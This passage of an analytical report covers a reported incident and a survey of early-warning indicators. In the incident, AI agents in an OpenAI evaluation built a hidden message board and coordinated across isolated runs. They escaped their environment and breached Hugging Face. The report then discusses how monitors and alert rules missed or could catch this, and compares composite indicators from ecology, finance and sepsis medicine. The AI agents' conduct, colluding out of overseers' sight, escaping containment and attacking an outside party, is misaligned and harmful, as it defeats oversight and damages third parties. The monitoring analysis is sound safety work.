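| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | Everyone | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | Security responders | Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

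By the time responders had looked into the June 27 alert, they knew that agents in an evaluation had set up their own channel and were using it to move around the network, so the signal was no longer weak. A composite indicator could have repeated the alarm, but the people who had to decide already had the main facts. They may also have had an innocent explanation, because an evaluation of hacking skill produces activity that looks like hacking. On-call staff also learn to expect that an alert will turn out to be harmless, as people do with most alarms for rare events.

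Some information did remain scattered. The team that saw the message board in late May and the responders who found one on June 27 each had only one sighting. Together, the sightings would have shown that the behaviour had lasted for a month, which is far more worrying than either sighting alone. A shared incident log would have been enough to establish this, without any statistics. On July 5, responders treated the damage as a security fault and repaired the service. The repair cleared the message board as a side effect, but agents had built another by July 8.

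### Twelve hundred agents

Between July 8 and 13 there was a great deal of telemetry, but apparently nobody was watching the relevant part of it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined this period with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so those on the board were a small minority.

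An average of fewer than 60 messages per agent over five days might not stand out in any one agent's record. The total, about 570 an hour, is much easier to see. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message and sent over a thousand messages. Suppose healthy agents leave 100 unnecessary entries an hour in a shared service, with a standard deviation of 10. An extra 200 an hour is then 20 standard deviations above normal. In this incident, a plain count over all agents could have given a warning days before the intrusion if someone had chosen to count those entries.

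A monitor could also look for links between runs that the experiment was designed to isolate. Isolated agents may behave alike because they share a model or have similar tasks, but one agent's unusual wording should not appear in the work of another with a different task. Looking for such links is structural aggregation in a strict sense, since each message could be harmless and only the relation between the agents shows that the isolation has failed.

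OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so the claim shows that they can recognise this case but is weaker evidence that they would catch future incidents.

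By late October, OpenAI had replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, over 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that no independent check of this result has appeared. A replay of one incident also measures only the delay before an alert, not the rate of false alarms, so a monitor that raised an alarm every half hour would do just as well.

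A real case from September 2026 is better evidence, although it is only one case. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The expanded system combines signals in stages. Classifiers that need little compute look for suspicious patterns inside the model, a second model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent can then read the whole history. For sensitive work, Diario TI reports, a last stage compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before it alerts anyone. Because the classifiers may miss new kinds of misconduct, the system also sends the second model a random 5 per cent of the traffic they did not flag. If the classifiers miss some kind of misconduct completely, there is still a 95 per cent chance that at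 least one of 60 independent instances will be reviewed, though the second model must then recognise it as misconduct.

### Signals nobody combined and alerts nobody acted on

Better statistics could have helped with the misrouted requests, the idle sessions and the message board traffic, where nobody had combined the many small pieces of evidence. They would have done little about the GPT-4o testers or the alert of June 27, where people saw the signal and chose to continue. In cases like those two, a more sensitive detector would mostly give operators more alerts to overrule.

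On June 27, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. In response to this failure, OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule will be easier to keep if false alarms are rare, since each one may interrupt expensive work.

Other warnings never passed through a monitoring system. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that two employees told executives months before the incident that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly, and no new safeguards followed. The warning concerned a gap in the telemetry, so combining the existing streams could not have revealed it.

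### Hindsight and missing cases

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies responsible for them. METR's investigation is a partial exception, but it focused on July 7 to 13 and excluded OpenAI's response. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information. They say that, except where noted, these removals did not affect their conclusions. The detailed account of the decisions made in May and June still comes from OpenAI.

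OpenAI's judgement of its own conduct differs slightly between the two documents. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on both, notes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response according to the technical report, but "should have" according to the shorter summary. "Should have" implies that staff made a mistake with the information they had, while "could have" leaves open that the signals only became clear afterwards.

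Hindsight makes early signs easy to find. If a developer takes one reading a day from each of 10,000 streams, an investigator searching the 30 days before an incident has 300,000 readings to look through. Even if every stream was healthy, about 810 of those readings will lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and an investigator who knows what went wrong can usually find a few that seem to fit. The message board and the testers' unease are stronger evidence because people noticed them before the harm. The same caution applies to any composite that someone designs after an incident and tests on that same incident.

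All four cases are also public because something went visibly wrong. Incidents that staff stop early seldom get a long report, and slow declines that nobody notices get none. Companies also choose what to disclose. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News.

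The most important missing figure is how many similar signals led to nothing. Suppose a company releases 200 updates, four of them do harm, and testers felt uneasy before all four. If they also felt uneasy about 10 per cent of the other 196, then about one uneasy reaction in six came before harm. If they felt uneasy about half of the others, the proportion falls to about one in 25. Reports on the four failures would read the same in both cases. Judging the June 27 decision fairly would likewise require knowing how many similar alerts the same staff had reviewed and rightly let pass.

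## Composite warning indicators in ecology, finance and medicine

Reports on AI incidents rarely include a count of false alarms. Ecologists, economists and doctors can sometimes count them, because they have experiments with control groups or records covering decades and hundreds of thousands of patients. Researchers in these fields have therefore tested composite indicators more rigorously, with mixed results.

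### Critical slowing down

A lake can stay clear through years of fertiliser run-off and then turn murky within a season. Ecologists call such a shift a critical transition and the threshold at which it happens a tipping point. The lake's average state may barely change before the threshold, so a chart of the mean gives little warning. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes a sign that can appear earlier, called critical slowing down. Near many tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

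A simple model shows what this does to the data. Let $x_t$ be the system's distance from its usual state at time $t$, and let

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + s\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $a$ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. In a steady state, the variance $V$ must satisfy $V = a^2V + s^2$, so

$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-a^2}.$$

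The number $a$ is also the correlation between one reading and the next (the autocorrelation). As recovery slows, $a$ approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. The table uses $s = 1$.

| $a$ | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance | Standard error of a variance estimated from 100 readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.78 | 30% |
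| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 | 44% |

Between $a = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$ the variance almost quadruples, although the mean is still zero and the noise is no stronger. As the last column shows, successive readings resemble each other more as the threshold approaches, so each one adds less information just when a precise estimate would be most useful. A rise in $a$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the variance by only 17 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance with 100 readings.

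Variance is also ambiguous by itself. If the weather becomes more erratic and $s$ doubles, the variance quadruples even though the system is as stable as before. The autocorrelation would not change, so it makes sense to look at both. Scheffer and colleagues add a third sign for systems with many connected parts: the parts tend to move together more closely before a transition.

Their review collects examples from several fields. Autocorrelation rose before all eight abrupt climate changes in one analysis of ancient records, and the variance of the brain's electrical activity can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. Market signals are less regular, with volatility rising before some crashes while others follow unusual calm. Traders who discover a reliable pattern also tend to remove it by profiting from it.

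### Experiments with water fleas and a lake

John Drake and Blaine Griffen tested the theory in 2010 on laboratory populations of *Daphnia*, a small water flea. They gradually worsened the environment of some populations until they died out, and kept conditions constant for others. Four indicators, including the coefficient of variation and autocorrelation, signalled the approaching threshold as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, beforehand. Drake and Griffen also summed the normalised indicators and reported that these composites predicted better than the single indicators.

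Boettiger (2011) was less impressed in *Warning Signals in Ecological Systems*, an entry in his public research notebook. He notes that the paper's main results compare 30 deteriorating populations as a group with 30 controls, and that, according to its supplement, every indicator except the coefficient of variation was wrong more often than right. Averaging over 30 independent populations reduces noise by a factor of about 5.5, but a fishery manager usually has only one population to watch.

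Adding an indicator that tends to move in the wrong direction makes a composite worse. For example, if one indicator rises by 1 standard deviation before a collapse and three others each fall by 0.2, and all four are independent, their standardised sum rises by only $(1 - 0.6)/2 = 0.2$, so the first indicator is better alone. In the notebook entry, "wrong" could mean either that an indicator moved in the wrong direction or that it rose too little to pass a statistical test. In the second case, the indicator may still carry some information, and a composite could improve on its parts.

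The controls are the most valuable part of the experiment. Drake and Griffen found the warning signals harder to interpret without them, because the populations had also fluctuated before conditions began to worsen.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment in which ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake as a control. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the transition was complete, but the food web was already reorganising by then. Whether this was early warning or early detection therefore depends on which stage counts as the harm. The experiment also used only one lake and one control, and the researchers knew what change they were trying to cause.

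### Records chosen because of a collapse

Most evidence on large natural systems comes from historical records, and researchers usually choose a record because something dramatic happened in it. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how this selection can produce false warning signals. The fallacy is named after trials in which a prosecutor argues that because an innocent person would be very unlikely to match a description, a defendant who matches it is very unlikely to be innocent. The reasoning fails because several innocent people in a large city may match the description.

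They simulated a population that is stable above a threshold size and dies out below it. Conditions never worsened, so the population was not approaching a tipping point, but in 266 runs random births and deaths carried it below the threshold. For each of these runs, they took the 500 readings before the collapse and computed the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window of 250 readings. They measured the trend in each statistic with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of values in rising order minus the share in falling order. If 8 of 10 pairs rise and 2 fall, $\tau$ is 0.6.

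Autocorrelation and variance were both more likely to rise in the simulations that collapsed than in the simulations as a whole. A stable population tends to return to its usual size, so it can only reach the threshold through a quick series of steps in the same direction. Such a series looks like autocorrelation, and it also increases the variance because it takes the population far from its mean.

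Boettiger and Hastings do not count these cases as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because most populations in the same position at the moment of the forecast would have recovered. Cutting the record off earlier isn't a general solution, because nobody knows exactly where the final excursion begins and an early cut would also remove part of a genuine signal.

The objection applies to the eight climate records, which researchers studied because the climate had changed abruptly. It weakens that evidence but does not eliminate it, because even if 70 per cent of chance transitions showed rising autocorrelation, all eight would show it only about 6 per cent of the time. AI incident reports have the same selection problem, but ecologists can avoid it in the laboratory by counting every replicate, including those that survive.

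Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of a system approaching one kind of tipping point, and it gave no false signals in the 266 runs. This method tests for a more specific pattern than a general rise in variance. They caution that model-based methods can still be affected by the bias, and such a method could also miss a different kind of transition.

### Shifts that give no warning

Critical slowing down occurs as a system gradually approaches a threshold, so there is no reason to expect it before other kinds of shift. Scheffer and colleagues mention two: a rare extreme event, such as a hurricane, can knock a stable system into a different state, and outside conditions can change quickly and permanently. Chance can also cause a shift, as in the simulations above. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up to those simulations, points out that any unusually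 large random deviation can look like a warning, whether or not the system then collapses.

The indicators can miss even a gradual approach to a tipping point if the record is too short or if a change in the pattern of outside disturbances masks the slowing. They can also rise before a much milder change, because recovery also slows near some thresholds that do not lead to collapse. Even a clear trend does not show when the shift will occur, since a disturbance often triggers it before the system reaches its tipping point.

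### The European Central Bank's stress index

Economists who measure financial crises have put more effort into how to combine signals. *CISS* (Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca, 2012) introduced the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress, which the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes. The indicator covers five parts of the financial system: money markets, bonds, shares, foreign exchange, and banks and other intermediaries. It uses three measures of stress for each, such as price volatility or the extra interest that risky borrowers pay.

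The first step replaces each measure with its rank in its own history, so that a value higher than 90 per cent of past values becomes 0.9. The average of the three ranks is the sub-index $s_i$ for that market. The index is then

$$\mathrm{CISS}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_i w_j\, s_{i,t}\, s_{j,t}\, \rho_{ij,t},$$

where $w_i$ is the market's weight and $\rho_{ij,t}$ is the recent correlation between markets $i$ and $j$. This is how investors compute the risk of a portfolio, which is higher when its assets tend to fall together.

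This example uses two markets with equal weights. The last column shows the square of the plain average, which is the formula's result when the correlation is 1.

| State of the markets | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Correlation | Index | Squared average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both calm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One under stress | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Both under stress, uncorrelated | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
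| Both under stress, correlated | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The index is highest when markets are stressed together, but only because their correlation is also high. When the correlation is zero, stress levels of 0.9 in one market and 0.1 in the other give an index of 0.21, while levels of 0.5 in both give 0.13. The index therefore depends heavily on the correlation estimate.

That estimate takes time to adjust. Each week, the covariance between two markets becomes 93 per cent of its previous value plus 7 per cent of the latest product $(s_i - 0.5)(s_j - 0.5)$, and the variances follow the same rule. Suppose two markets have been uncorrelated, with each sub-index spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both sub-indices then jump to 0.95 and stay there. The index is 0.52 after one week, 0.65 after four and 0.78 after ten, although stress in the two markets hasn't changed since the first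 week. Giving more weight to the latest week would make the estimate react sooner but also fluctuate more.

In the pooling formulas, correlation in the baseline weakens the evidence from many machines. The stress index instead treats high current correlation as part of what it measures. This could easily mislead when calm markets move together, as they did around 2005, but the index stayed low then because it multiplies the correlations by the levels of stress.

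The ranks make the index robust to extreme values. Holló and colleagues compared a version that used only the data available at each date with one that used the full record, and the two differed by 0.015 on average. But ranks cannot exceed 1, so a reading slightly worse than any before gets the same rank as one ten times worse.

Holló and colleagues set the weights by estimating how strongly stress in each market had reduced industrial production. They averaged eight sets of estimates, which gave weights from 14 per cent for shares to 25 per cent for intermediaries. The index changed little with other sets of weights, which is reassuring but also suggests that the five sub-indices often rise and fall together.

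### Present stress and future crises

Holló and colleagues call financial stress indices coincident indicators, and the abstract of the ECB working paper (Holló, 2012) uses the phrase "contemporaneous stress". In *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator*, Danielsson (2017) reports that the ECB's index, which runs from 0 to 1, stood at 0.08 in June 2007, as the financial crisis was starting. It reached 0.71 when the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and 0.84 that December, after the worst was over. Its lowest values came in the five years before the crisis, when banks were taking the risks that caused it.

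Danielsson compares the indicator to a gauge on a dam that gives its highest reading after the dam has burst. He also objects to using it to decide whether banks may draw on capital reserves built up in good times. This objection seems weaker, because a measure of present stress is a reasonable guide to when banks need the reserves, even though it is a very bad guide to when they should build them.

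Whether the index gave a warning also depends on the harm in question. It first reached an extreme level in August 2007, when the bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds. That was too late to warn of the market turmoil but more than a year before Lehman's failure, after which the damage to the wider economy became severe. Holló and colleagues found that a rise in the index was followed by a sharp fall in industrial production when the index was above a certain threshold, but had no statistically significant effect below it.

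Chavleishvili and Kremer (2025), in *CISS of death*, tested this link with a new daily version of the index, which forecast the risk of very weak short-term growth better than other financial indicators did. An index that detects market stress can therefore also give early warning of a recession. Every US recession in their data coincided with high stress, but some periods of high stress came without a recession, so the warning is far from certain. They also calculated how high the index must be before chance is an unlikely explanation, which partly answers Danielsson's complaint that the ECB published the index without any margin of error.

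To warn of the financial crisis itself, economists need to measure something that changes earlier. Macrosynergy's *Signaling systemic risk* summarises an ECB proposal for an index of vulnerabilities, which build up slowly and make a system fragile before any shock arrives. In past data, such an index would have been high years before crises. It can't predict when a shock will come, so its warning is weaker. Lenton (2011) uses "early warning" for a range of claims, from knowing that an event could occur, to judging that it is becoming more likely, to forecasting its timing. A vulnerability index supports the second kind of claim.

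All of these tests rest on very few crises. Holló and colleagues admit that the designer of a stress index has many choices to make and hardly any events to test them on. They checked their own index mainly by matching its peaks to well-known events, such as the 1987 stock market crash and the terrorist attacks of 2001. This test is fairly easy to pass, because almost any year has some bad news that could explain a peak. When the index stayed low during the Asian crisis of 1997, they concluded that the crisis had not caused systemic stress in the euro area. They may well be right, but if low readings during a crisis can be explained this way, few results could count as misses.

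### Early warning scores in hospitals

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians introduced in Britain in 2012, combines routine bedside measurements of hospital patients. Breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness each get 0 to 3 points depending on how far they are from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. A total of 5 or more triggers an urgent review, and a total of 7 or more triggers an emergency response.

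Under NEWS, a patient who takes 22 breaths a minute gets 2 points, plus 1 point each for an oxygen saturation of 95 per cent, a systolic blood pressure of 108, a pulse of 95 and a temperature of 38.2 °C. None of these readings is alarming alone, but the total of 6 calls for a review. A single reading that gets 3 points also calls for one, whatever the total. NEWS therefore uses both the sum and the maximum of the scores. An operator of a distributed AI system might do the same to catch both changes spread across many signals and changes confined to a few.

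The score is easy to calculate and check, but it uses the same limits for everyone. A fit patient with a resting pulse of 40 gets 3 points, while one whose pulse has risen from 55 to 88 gets none. It also ignores correlations, so a fever that raises both temperature and pulse counts twice. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, such scores are less able to detect the complex early changes of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Several studies of past records found that machine-learning models could predict sepsis 4 to 12 hours before the conventional scores. Results on past records are often better than results on the wards, as hospitals found with the best-known commercial model.

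### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems, released a sepsis model in 2018 that computed a risk score for each patient from data in the record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a team led by Andrew Wong tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. *Physiological Data Integration* reports that the model's AUC was 0.63, not much better than guessing, and that it caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests elsewhere with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

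The alert load depends on how one counts. If 12 per cent of flagged patients have sepsis, there are about eight flagged patients for each real case, with each patient counted once. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, gives about 109 alerts per real case for the same study, because it includes repeated alerts and counts each as right only if sepsis follows soon. A nurse who has to answer every alert faces a load closer to the second figure.

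In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system trains further on its own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use across 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases.

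| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per case of sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Median lead time before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Median lead time before clinicians acted, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

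The new version performed better at every site than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Most alerts were still false, as expected for a condition that affected 3.3 per cent of visits. Thresholds also differed so much between hospitals that one could not safely use another's.

A high AUC did not mean a longer warning. Emory had one of the best AUCs but the shortest lead time, probably in part because 72 per cent of its cases began in the emergency department, where patients are often very ill when they arrive.

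The 60 per cent figure also excludes some of the hardest cases. The model's early scores are unreliable without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before they had a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there.

### What counts as a prediction

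Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 patient visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, without showing staff the scores. Hiding the scores matters because a live alert can change the outcome it predicts. If a doctor treats a patient quickly after an alert and the patient recovers, the alert may be recorded as false. An alert can also prompt the doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help the patient meet the formal definition of sepsis, so the alert may be recorded as correct.

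Dutta and colleagues compared three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, 1.2 to 2.9 per cent of visits involved sepsis, and the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94. The definition with the highest AUC had the fewest cases, so its alerts were not the most reliable. Under the definition Epic had used in training, at a threshold that caught 82 per cent of cases, about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

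Much of the good overall result came from easy cases. Two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and sepsis was very rare among them. The AUC under the training definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, whom doctors are more likely to need advice about.

The AUC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore come from suspicions that doctors had already acted on. Removing scores after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under the same definition, but this offers limited reassurance because the definition dates the start of sepsis from the first of those orders.

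### Whether alerts save lives

An accurate, early alert helps only if it leads to better treatment. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether treatment improved, and *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) describes the clinical impact of such models as still largely uncertain.

One of the models in that review, TREWS, has monitored about 590,000 patients at five US hospitals. In a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues, patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours than if it went unconfirmed for longer. The difference was 3.3 percentage points after adjustment for how ill the patients were. But response times were not randomized. Clinicians may have responded faster when a case was clear or the ward was quiet, and either could improve a patient's chances regardless of the model.

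A randomised trial gives better evidence. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues switched on electronic sepsis alerts in 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, in random order, and published the results in late 2024. Among about 60,000 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15 per cent lower with the alerts, after adjustment. The rule was much simpler than Epic's model and raised an alert when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial tested the alert together with the staff's response to it, so the same rule could achieve less in a hospital where staff don't have time to respond.
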